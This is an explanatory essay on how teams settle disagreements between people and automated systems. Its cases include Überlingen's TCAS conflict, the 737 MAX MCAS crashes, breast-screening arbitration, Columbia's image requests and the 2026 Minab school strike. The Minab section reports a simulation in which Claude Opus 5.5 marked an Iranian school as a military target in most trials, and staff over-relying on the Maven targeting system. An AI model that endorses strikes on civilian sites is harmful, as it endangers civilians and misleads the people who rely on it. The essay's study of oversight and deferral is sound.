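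The written rules contradicted each other. The Tupolev's manual treated obeying the controller as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, yet prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but told pilots to follow its orders. ICAO's procedures let pilots use their best judgement. European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS when its orders conflicted with the controller's, but it did not bind either airline. Only the Boeing's crew had practised TCAS orders in a simulator.

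The same conflict had nearly caused a disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. A Boeing 747 crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had ordered a climb, and narrowly missed another airliner. The two aircraft carried 677 people, and the sudden manoeuvre injured 100.

The Tupolev's crew first noticed the other aircraft on their display 134 seconds before the collision and 84 seconds before the first TCAS warning. That was long enough to agree whose instruction they would follow. Once the two instructions conflicted, the instructor had only seconds to choose, and he kept following the one he had already begun to obey.

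### Why TCAS now has priority over the controller

International rules now settle this conflict in favour of TCAS. EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, explains that ICAO requires pilots to follow a TCAS order, officially called a "resolution advisory", even if a controller tells them to do something else. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* has the same rule, with an exception if following the order would endanger the aircraft.

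EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) also gives the pilot a standard reply to a conflicting instruction, "Unable, TCAS RA". The reply takes about two seconds, and the pilot doesn't have to explain it. Once the pilot has reported the order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

The rule works partly because the TCAS computers in the two aircraft coordinate their orders, so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both computers choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its order. This is a good tie-break because both computers apply it the same way, even though the address has no bearing on which direction is better.

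TCAS also has more recent information than the controller. It recalculates the danger every second, while the Zurich radar screen updated every 12 seconds. When the controller repeated his instruction, the Boeing was already responding to a TCAS order to descend, but his screen did not clearly show the descent until eight seconds before the collision. However, TCAS and the controller both relied on the altitudes that the aircraft's transponders reported, so a faulty altimeter could mislead both.

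The benefit depends on nearly everyone following the rule. If each crew independently follows its order with probability *f* and otherwise does the opposite, they both climb or both descend with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). This is 50% if *f* is 0.5, 18% if it is 0.9 and about 2% if it is 0.99. The danger is therefore greatest when crews are divided over whom to obey. EUROCONTROL warns that inappropriate responses can create more risk than having no TCAS at all.

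Many pilots still don't respond correctly. FlightGlobal reports on a EUROCONTROL study of 1,184 TCAS orders, each lasting at least eight seconds, in busy European airspace. After eight seconds, pilots were following 38% of the orders correctly and doing the opposite in 33% of cases. Most were orders to level off, which pilots often consider unnecessary because they are about to do so anyway. But compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30% either. EUROCONTROL couldn't establish how much the poor compliance reduced safety. It separately reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft came too close. In two of the seven most severe, a crew had not followed TCAS.

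A tie-break rule therefore needs practice as well as clear wording, so that people can recognise the conflict and act on the rule without debating it again.

### When automation prevailed on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show the danger of giving automation priority without adequate safeguards. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air appeared too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

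On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing had intended every MAX to warn the pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which neither of these aircraft had. The second sensor's readings contradicted the first's, but MCAS did not use them and no working alert drew the crew's attention to them. Before the Lion Air accident, Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed.

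An off switch is of limited use if people can't take over afterwards. The pilots could switch off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail. A different Lion Air crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before it crashed, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but at their high speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that they couldn't adjust it by hand. Power to the motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

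Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and does not act if they differ too much. It also acts only once for each high reading, and never so strongly that the pilots can't counter it with the control column.

### When a machine should have priority

These accidents suggest four conditions for letting a machine's assessment prevail:

- It has a better record than the person in this kind of disagreement. High overall accuracy is not enough. If a machine is right 90% of the time, a person is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the machine is right in only 61% of their disagreements on a yes-or-no question.
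- It uses independent sensors or sources and compares them, so that one fault cannot control the result.
- People can see when its inputs conflict with each other or with other evidence.
- People can disengage it in time and then manage without it.

TCAS meets most of these conditions. It tracks traffic independently, issues its instructions aloud, and normally leaves the pilots to fly the manoeuvre. The original MCAS did not use independent sensors or make disagreement visible, and disengaging it did not always work. Its priority was also hidden from the pilots, who had never agreed to let a single sensor override them.

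A hospital without enough records to meet the first condition could still give its software priority in one direction. A high triage score would always bring a patient forward, but a low score would never overrule a nurse who wants the patient seen. This produces some unnecessary urgent examinations, but it prevents the software from keeping the grey, sweating man in the queue against the nurse's judgement.

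### Who may stop an action

When no adviser clearly deserves priority, a team can let any member stop the action without first persuading the others. Many airlines, for example, let either pilot call off a landing, and the pilot flying must then climb away. The drawback is that one mistaken person can stop something useful.

Suppose each checker wrongly approves 20% of dangerous actions and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones, and the checkers' errors are independent. The last two columns are based on an assumed rate of 50 dangerous actions per 1,000 proposed.

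| Rule | Dangerous actions approved | Safe actions halted | Wrong actions per 1,000 | Wrong halts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 20% | 10% | 10 | 95 |
| Two people, either may stop | 4% | 19% | 2 | 181 |
| Three people, anyone may stop | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.4 | 257 |
| Three people, majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% | 5 | 27 |

Adding a second person with the power to stop the action avoids eight wrong actions but causes about 86 more wrong halts. This is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrong halt. With three people, letting any one of them stop the action is better than a majority vote only if a wrong action does more than about 48 times as much harm.

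Requiring two people to agree before acting lets either one stop the action. This rule suits actions that nobody can undo, such as a military strike, but it protects less when one person copies the other. If each person alone would approve 20% of dangerous actions and they judge independently, the pair approves 4%. If the second person instead repeats the first person's answer half the time, the pair approves 12%.

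The power to stop should end when stopping becomes more dangerous than continuing. Before take-off, airline crews calculate the speed beyond which the aircraft could no longer stop on the remaining runway. They stop for a serious warning below that speed, but above it they normally take off, even if an engine fails, and deal with the problem in the air. They settle this beforehand because they would have no time to work it out during the take-off run.

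### Majorities, senior people and default actions

A majority vote among redundant channels, such as three sensors measuring the same thing, reduces both wrong actions and wrong halts, and is fast enough for software to use continuously. It can fail when most of the channels share a fault. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar readings over Spain. The flight computers rejected the third sensor, which was right, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. A display that showed which sensor the computers had rejected, and why, would help a crew in this situation.

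Letting the senior person decide is quick and makes it clear who is responsible. It is reasonable when people disagree about priorities, such as how much risk to accept for a patient who can't be asked. For questions of fact, it works only as well as the senior person knows that kind of case. The Tupolev's instructor had thousands of flying hours but no simulator practice with TCAS orders, and he overruled a copilot who probably understood the system better. A hospital or airline can keep this as its general rule but list the situations in which another rule applies.

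A default action keeps the team from being left without a decision. It should be the action with the lower expected harm. For the triage nurse, this means bringing the patient forward. For the officers who can't agree on the risk to civilians, it means not firing, even though the target may escape. If a prescribing program recommends penicillin and there is a bad reaction in the patient's file, the default could be a suitable drug from another family.

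A default also gives an advantage to whoever prefers it, because they can win by prolonging the discussion. The team should therefore set the default and the deadline before anyone knows who supports which option. Sometimes no safe default exists. At Überlingen, staying at the same altitude would have led to a collision, so the crews needed to know which order to follow.

### Two people to confirm a face match

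Remote biometric identification systems recognise people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a security camera to a watch list. Under *Article 14*(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a system scans 100,000 people in a station and wrongly matches ten of them to the watch list. With the error rates in the table, one officer would confirm two of the ten false matches. If two officers worked separately and both had to confirm a match, they would confirm 0.4 false matches on average, but they would also reject 19% of true matches instead of 10%. The second check helps less if both officers look at the same blurred photograph, and the law does not require them to use separate evidence.

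An explanatory passage in the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. This makes the rule easier to follow on a night shift, but the operator may already have accepted the match, so the other person should answer before hearing the operator's view.

The EU AI Act exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person requirement if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule's effect will therefore depend partly on national law, since police and border officers are among the people most likely to use such systems under time pressure. The requirement does not apply yet, because an amendment in 2026 moved its start date from August of that year to 2 December 2027.

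### Act, but agree what would change the plan

A tie-break rule settles what to do now without settling who is right. If the action is reversible, the decider can go ahead and name a sign that will trigger a change of course. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls after an operation. Most of the team thinks she needs fluids, but a junior doctor suspects internal bleeding. The leader could say:

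> We'll treat this as dehydration for now. If her pressure drops below 90 again in the next 15 minutes, we call the surgeon at once. Sam, please watch the monitor.

Saying this takes about 12 seconds. It gives the dissent a practical role and spares the junior doctor from reopening the argument as the patient gets worse.

A useful sign is much more likely to appear if the minority is right than if it is wrong. Suppose the team gives bleeding a 20% chance, and the pressure would drop again in 60% of patients who are bleeding and 5% of those who are not. If it drops, the probability of bleeding rises to 75%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 10%. A sign that appears equally often in both groups, such as the patient feeling unwell, would not change the probability.

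The sign must also appear while there is still time to act on it, and whoever watches for it needs permission to start the change without another discussion. For the Tupolev's crew, the first TCAS order to climb could have been such a sign if they had agreed on it beforehand. It came 36 seconds before the collision, and the order to climb faster came eight seconds before.

A team that reacts to every small change may keep switching plans, while one that demands too much evidence may never switch. The designers of TCAS faced the same choice. TCAS can reverse an order if the aircraft are moving in the wrong directions, but the designers set strict conditions because frequent reversals would make pilots trust it less. One condition was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The aircraft at Überlingen descended at nearly the same height, so TCAS never reversed its orders.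 According to BFU, EUROCONTROL found that a modification developed before the accident would have produced a reversal, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

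## Escalate a disagreement against a deadline

A team that can't settle a disagreement may be able to escalate it to someone with more authority, expertise or time. The answer is useful only if it arrives while the team can still act on it. At Überlingen, the Karlsruhe controller's warning never got through.

### The parts of an escalation path

A hospital can decide beforehand what starts an escalation, who receives it, what the message contains, how long the recipient has to answer, and what happens if nobody does. Here is one possible path for a triage nurse who disagrees with a doctor about the grey, sweating man, assuming the patient can wait about four minutes.

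| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A nurse and a doctor disagree about whether a patient can wait, and waiting could kill him |
| Recipient | The senior emergency doctor on duty, then a named deputy |
| Message | The dissent line, and the time by which the nurse needs an answer |
| Time allowed | Two minutes for the senior doctor, then one for the deputy |
| If nobody answers | The nurse brings the patient forward |

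The last row matters most on a busy night, when senior staff are least likely to answer. Without a default action, an unanswered call leaves the man in the queue, which is the outcome the doctor wanted.

If the senior doctor and the deputy each have an 80% chance of answering in time, independently of each other, there is only a 4% chance that neither will. The deputy helps much less if the two are usually busy with the same patient, so the hospital should choose a deputy who works elsewhere. The nurse shouldn't need the doctor's permission to call.

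### What should trigger an escalation

The simplest trigger for escalation is any disagreement. Software can detect it, and nobody has to judge how serious the case is. But the nurse and the software in the earlier example disagree on 38% of patients, so a department that sees 29 patients an hour would escalate about 11 of them. It would still miss the 6% of patients whom both get wrong.

Escalating only the disagreements where a mistake could do serious harm might halve that number. But someone has to judge the harm, which may be what the advisers disagree about.

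With a low-confidence trigger, the software escalates a case when its estimated chance of being right falls below a set level, such as 70%, even if there is no disagreement. This depends on calibration, because an overconfident system keeps cases that it should escalate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines a confidence score as calibrated if predictions given confidence *p* are right with probability *p*.

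Finally, any one member can request escalation, as under the two-challenge rule. This can catch problems that no score measures, such as a receptionist's sense that a man "looks wrong", but only if people are willing to speak up. A sensible combination is to escalate automatically when a split could lead to a death, and to let any member request escalation in other cases.

### Learning to defer

Researchers also train models to decide which cases to hand over. In learning to defer, a model either answers a case itself or passes it to a person. Let *x* be the information the model has, *y* the right answer, *f*(*x*) the model's answer and *h* the person's. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. Training looks for the *f* and *r* that make the average of this loss as small as possible:

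(1 − *r*(*x*)) × [*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) × ([*h* ≠ *y*] + *c*)

Each square bracket equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The burden of asking the person, *c*, is expressed as a fraction of the harm from a wrong answer.

According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), the best rule when asking a person carries no penalty is to defer if the person is more likely to be right than the model's most probable answer. If asking carries a penalty *c*, the person's chance of being right must exceed the model's by more than *c*. For example, if *c* is 0.05, a model with 70% confidence should defer to a doctor who is right on 85% of such cases. A model with 60% confidence should keep the case if the doctor would be right 62% of the time. A low-confidence trigger would have sent the doctor that second case for a gain of only two percentage points in accuracy.

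A person can be more accurate than even the best possible model if they have information the model lacks, such as the patient's colour. But choosing between the person's answer and the model's can waste some of the information they have between them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with a simulation in which the model receives one feature of each case and the expert sees another. Neither feature alone is enough to get every case right. Even a rule that always picks the right answer when one of them has it fails when both are wrong, though the two features together might have given the answer. In such cases, asking the person for the missing fact is better than handing them the decision.

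Training a model to refer cases to experts usually requires every expert to label many past cases, and the developer has to retrain the model when the staff change. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid this with software that lists the plausible answers to a case and then chooses the expert who is best at telling them apart. In tests on everyday images and photographs of skin lesions, this method needed up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert and kept its accuracy when data were scarce.

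Another method learns whom to ask while it is in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this with three simulated experts, each reliable on different kinds of image, and set the penalty for a consultation at a twentieth of the penalty for an error. The system learned to send images to the more suitable experts instead of deferring to all of them equally. Learning whom to ask on a hospital rota is much harder than learning the fixed skills of three simulated experts.

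Learning to defer also has a drawback for any team that relies on dissent, because people can't object to the model's answers on cases they never see. A hospital using this method would need people to review a sample of the cases the model handles alone.

### Breast screening, where arbitrators settle the disagreement

Breast screening provides the best measurements of what happens when a person and an AI disagree and someone else decides. Arbitrators can take days, so the results show how well people judge such disagreements without time pressure. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, or breast X-ray, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers would recall.

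In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women, and a panel discussed every woman flagged by any of the three. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes it as a prospective study of a whole screening population, run between 2021 and 2022. One radiologist and the AI together led to the detection of 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

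A later analysis of the same trial by Dembrower and colleagues found that the panel recalled about 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and about 14% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with about 3% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The panel seems to have demanded much stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. It could probably have found more cancers by recalling more of the women whom only the AI had flagged, though nobody knows how many of those it dismissed had a visible tumour.

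MASAI, another Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI routed each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. With AI support, radiologists detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 under standard reading, and did 44% fewer readings. But they could see the AI's marks while reading, so MASAI doesn't show how arbitrators treat an independent AI assessment.

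*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on arbitration. The researchers used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with a Google system's. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases, without affecting anyone's care. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

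Using AI halved the number of initial readings but increased the number of arbitrations. The share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40% if each arbitration counts as five readings. Under the same assumption, their published counts give a fall of about a third.

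The AI proposed recalling 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators cleared 2,307 of them (74%). They also cleared 93 women who did have cancer, about one in 26 of the AI recalls they reversed. The human reader had also flagged some of the women in these counts.

Doctors had found most of the 93 cancers only later, between screenings or at the next one. Before arbitration, the human reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. After arbitration, only 9% were still flagged, compared with 6% when both readers were human. Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. The final detection rates were similar, at 49.2% of all cancers with AI and 48.0% without it.

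Some of these reversals were reasonable. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 84 cancers whose location was known. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these and only the cancer in 24. It did not use earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators often had, and it showed the arbitrators boxes without confidence scores. Warren and colleagues suggest adding scores and explanations, or recalling women directly when the AI is very confident.

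Panels also dismissed early signs before AI was involved. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* looked at cancers that appeared between screenings in a Swiss programme. In 26.1% of these cases, radiologists had noticed an abnormality at the earlier screening, though not necessarily the later cancer, and discussed it at a conference. They investigated only about half of those cases further.

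### How a queue defeats an escalation path

An arbitrator in a hospital emergency has less time, and the delay grows quickly as cases accumulate. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and the time each case needs varies randomly around an average. If the reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour and *n* arrive each hour, the average time from sending a case to getting an answer is 60/(12 − *n*) minutes, including an average of five minutes for the review itself.

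| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to an answer | Unanswered after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 78% |

The reviewer has enough time for all the cases even at 11 an hour. Queues form because several cases sometimes arrive together, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up.

Under the any-split trigger, the emergency department above sends 11 cases an hour and waits an hour for each answer. Sending only the six with the most at stake would cut the wait to ten minutes. An increase like the one at the first London centre could be disastrous even for an emergency service that started with a short queue. If 4.5 cases an hour rose by 142%, to 10.9, the average wait for an answer would grow from 8 minutes to about 55.

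Each escalation also delays the cases behind it. At six cases an hour, one more case adds about 10 minutes to the others' total wait. At ten an hour, it adds two and a half hours. The penalty for asking in the learning-to-defer rule should therefore rise with the length of the queue. Recent research has begun to account for experts' limits. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies experts with too many cases, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies experts whose accuracy changes over time.

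A hospital can set its threshold by working backwards from the deadline. If it wants nine in ten cases answered within 15 minutes, this reviewer can take fewer than three cases an hour. Taking urgent cases first is cheaper than adding staff. If one of the 11 cases an hour is urgent and the reviewer takes it right after finishing the current case, the urgent case gets an answer in 10 minutes on average, while the average for the others rises only from 60 to 65 minutes. This works only if people don't mark everything as urgent.

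Overload can also cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because most of them turn out to be false. In Warren and colleagues' study, 93% of the arbitrated cases did not involve cancer, and the reviewers did not face a queue of emergencies. A reviewer under pressure may keep up by glancing at each case and approving the original recommendation, which keeps waiting times short but makes the second assessment nearly worthless. Raising the threshold leaves more time for each case but misses some real problems in the cases that no longer qualify. The break-even rule can help decide how high to set the threshold.

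### The requests for images of Columbia

An escalation can also fail when no other cases are waiting. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to a NASA teaching case (2011). Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell whether it had damaged the wing, so they wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

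The accident board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to its account in Spaceflight Now. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the strike, sent his request through the engineering department rather than the mission managers. Other officials approached the military informally. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked fellow managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images. She found no one who did and ended the effort without asking the engineers who wanted them.

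On 22 January, Rocha wrote an email objecting to the decision and addressed it to more than a dozen officials. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), he never sent it and gave a supervisor a printout instead. A NASA spokesman said that Rocha had apparently not sent the email because of its tone. Rocha told the accident board that he hadn't wanted to bypass his superiors.

Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had known about the damage by 22 January, the seventh day of the flight. The engineers therefore had about five days after seeing the film to get an answer in time for a rescue attempt.

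The engineers had no agreed recipient for their request for images, no deadline for a reply and no default action if the answer was unclear. Managers also wanted evidence of danger before asking for images, but the engineers needed the images to get that evidence. A request for a check should require much less proof than a request to abandon a plan, because an unnecessary check usually does much less harm.

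The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended that NASA create a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme. NASA later set up separate chains of authority for engineering and safety, along with a formal dissent process. Someone who can't accept a decision can take the dispute to the next level of management in both the project and the technical chain, and if necessary up to the head of the agency. The two sides normally write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. In urgent cases they can present these in person and do the paperwork afterwards. The procedure calls for quick resolution but sets no deadline, so its speed depends on the managers involved.

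### Formal dissent channels at two other agencies

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagree with it can file a non-concurrence against a position still under review, or a differing professional opinion against an established one. Under the rules in NRC (2023), a panel of knowledgeable employees reviewed each differing professional opinion, and a senior manager then decided. The rules set a target of 135 business days for a decision and a further 77 for an appeal. Senior officials could act sooner if an opinion concerned an immediate danger to the public.

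The NRC shortened these times in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports new targets of 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence, which used to take 59, and 11 to 21 for a differing professional opinion. The agency ranks each case by its importance for safety and frees the staff who handle it from other work. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but two cases are too few to show whether harder ones will get an equally careful review. According to Nuclear News, a major cause of the earlier delays was that staff had to do this work on top of their normal duties. Long queues were probably not the main cause, since the NRC handles ten or fewer cases a year.

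Even the new targets would have been too slow for Columbia. Eleven business days from Rocha's request on 21 January would have ended on 5 February, four days after the accident. Ranking cases by importance also carries a risk. Columbia's managers thought of foam strikes mainly as a maintenance problem, so if they had done the ranking, they might have put the engineers' objection near the bottom. Dissenters should therefore be able to challenge the ranking as well as the decision.

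Legislators also use these channels to see what an agency's staff think. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about its current overhaul of nuclear rules, and for the managers' replies.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1972 after disputes over the Vietnam War, lets diplomats send objections on foreign policy to the department's most senior officials. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, report an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017. The policy planning staff must acknowledge each message within two working days and normally reply in substance within 30 to 60 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*.

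That pace suits a dispute about long-term policy but not a fast-moving crisis. Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel* describes a dissent cable that diplomats in Kabul reportedly sent in July 2021. The two-day acknowledgement would only have confirmed receipt, and a reply at the normal pace could have arrived after the Taliban took the city on 15 August.

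The channel still exists, and the State Department (2026) refers to it in a section of its manual revised in January. It is less clear whether diplomats feel safe using it. *Trust is Gone* (2026) is a survey by AFSA, the diplomats' union, with 1,061 responses. Some respondents described pressure to make their reports fit Washington's political views and said that unwelcome news went unreported. The survey doesn't show how common this is, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

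POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020) reviewed dissent channels at six US agencies and found that many employees considered them a waste of time and feared retaliation, though some who had used them reported no retaliation. Some of the channels only record an objection, while others also require someone to resolve it. A team with a deadline needs the second kind, with a named person who must answer yes or no before the deadline.

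## Record dissent where the next decision will find it

A team that overrules an objection may face the same question again months or years later, often with different people in charge. A written record can pass the objection on to the new people, but, like the old penicillin note, it helps only if someone connects it with the new decision in time.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit a school in Minab, southern Iran. An intelligence analyst had noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but commanders reportedly never saw the note.

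### The note about the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood on the same block as a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and The New York Times (2026) reported that the site had once belonged to the base. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026) cites CNN's account of satellite images showing that the school and the base shared one compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. The school also had a website, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* traces its public presence back for years.

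The analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that people reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

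Reviewers will find a note in a separate tool only if they are diligent enough to search there. If five people review a site over the years, and each has a 10% chance of also searching the other tool, the chance that at least one of them finds the note is only 41%. If the note instead appears whenever someone opens the site's entry, reviewers don't have to search for it.

### A thousand targets in a day

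The US military used the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir, to plan strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that it combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. It can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of attacking them, cutting hours or days of work to minutes.

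US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes Bloomberg's reporting that this pace left less time for additional confirmation. US procedure includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the operation, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

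The rush explains only part of the failure, because a building stays in place and can be checked ahead of time. According to Albergotti's sources, the military would have chosen a compound like this one well in advance, and reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the last day or two. Reviewing 1,000 sites for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours of work, which 20 analysts could finish in a little over eight hours.

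Software could shorten the list. Suppose ten of the 1,000 entries are wrong, and an automatic comparison with public maps flags 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the right ones. An analyst would then examine about 58 sites, which takes less than ten hours. The comparison would still miss one wrong entry on average, so it can't replace the analysts' own notes.

### The warning that commanders reportedly overrode

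CNN's sources described a second failure. Yuan reports that both MIDB and MARS indicated that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use, but senior commanders overrode these warnings for "expediency". Under pressure from the Pentagon for more targets, staff first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that could threaten US forces. Many fixed, lower-priority sites kept old information, some of it ten years out of date. These priorities did not account for the danger of hitting the wrong building.

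If this account is right, nobody read the specific note and commanders dismissed the general warning. A specific note is much more useful for finding wrong entries. Suppose 1% of listed sites are now civilian buildings, making their entries wrong, and 60% of all entries carry a "needs updating" flag, including every wrong one. The flag raises the chance that an entry is wrong from 1% to only 1.7%. Suppose also that analysts have written "this looks like a school" on half of the wrong entries and on one in 200 of the correct ones. An entry with that remark has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

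Even a 1.7% chance justifies a ten-minute check before an attack that could kill more than a hundred people. But flagging most entries will probably cause alert fatigue.

### Stale data, human error or reliance on AI

In March, unnamed former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either failed to find public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information.

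In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review emphasized different causes. According to Torpey's description of the report, they blamed bad intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on Maven. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag stale records and contradictions, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

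Both accounts can be true. Someone could have made the wrong entry by mistake, and misplaced trust in the software could explain why nobody caught it. Each group may have assumed that someone or something else had checked it.

Albergotti's claim about AI now looks weaker. In simulated targeting decisions run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a target in 69% to 72% of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The simulation can't show what Maven did in February, but it is a reason not to assume that AI would have detected the school.

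David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision in the Minab strike (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Even if he is right, automation bias could have influenced that decision.

### What is established, and what rests on unnamed sources

Public satellite images and the school's website establish that the school was there. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) attributes the strike to at least one US missile, based on the agency's own investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of CENTCOM, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The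 US government has not directly accepted blame.

The accounts of the 2019 note, the overridden warnings and the overreliance on Maven all rest on reporting from unnamed officials or unpublished findings. Investigators from outside CENTCOM gave the command their findings in April. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relays Bloomberg's October report that the Pentagon would publish nothing before the 3 November elections. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case.

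Counts of the dead also differ. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the local prosecutor's total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and the UN mission's total of 157, including 123 children. The prosecutor's published categories add up to 155. Iranian state media gave higher figures, at least 175 in a March report by The Washington Post (2026) and 168 in the September Associated Press report. In every count, most of the dead were children.

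### Corrections that stop halfway

CENTCOM, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

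But Maven cannot correct the official databases. If it flags a school and the analyst only removes the school from that day's list, the database keeps the military label, and someone using another program may select the school again. The analyst needs to send the correction to the database where the error began, and whoever maintains that database has to accept or reject it.

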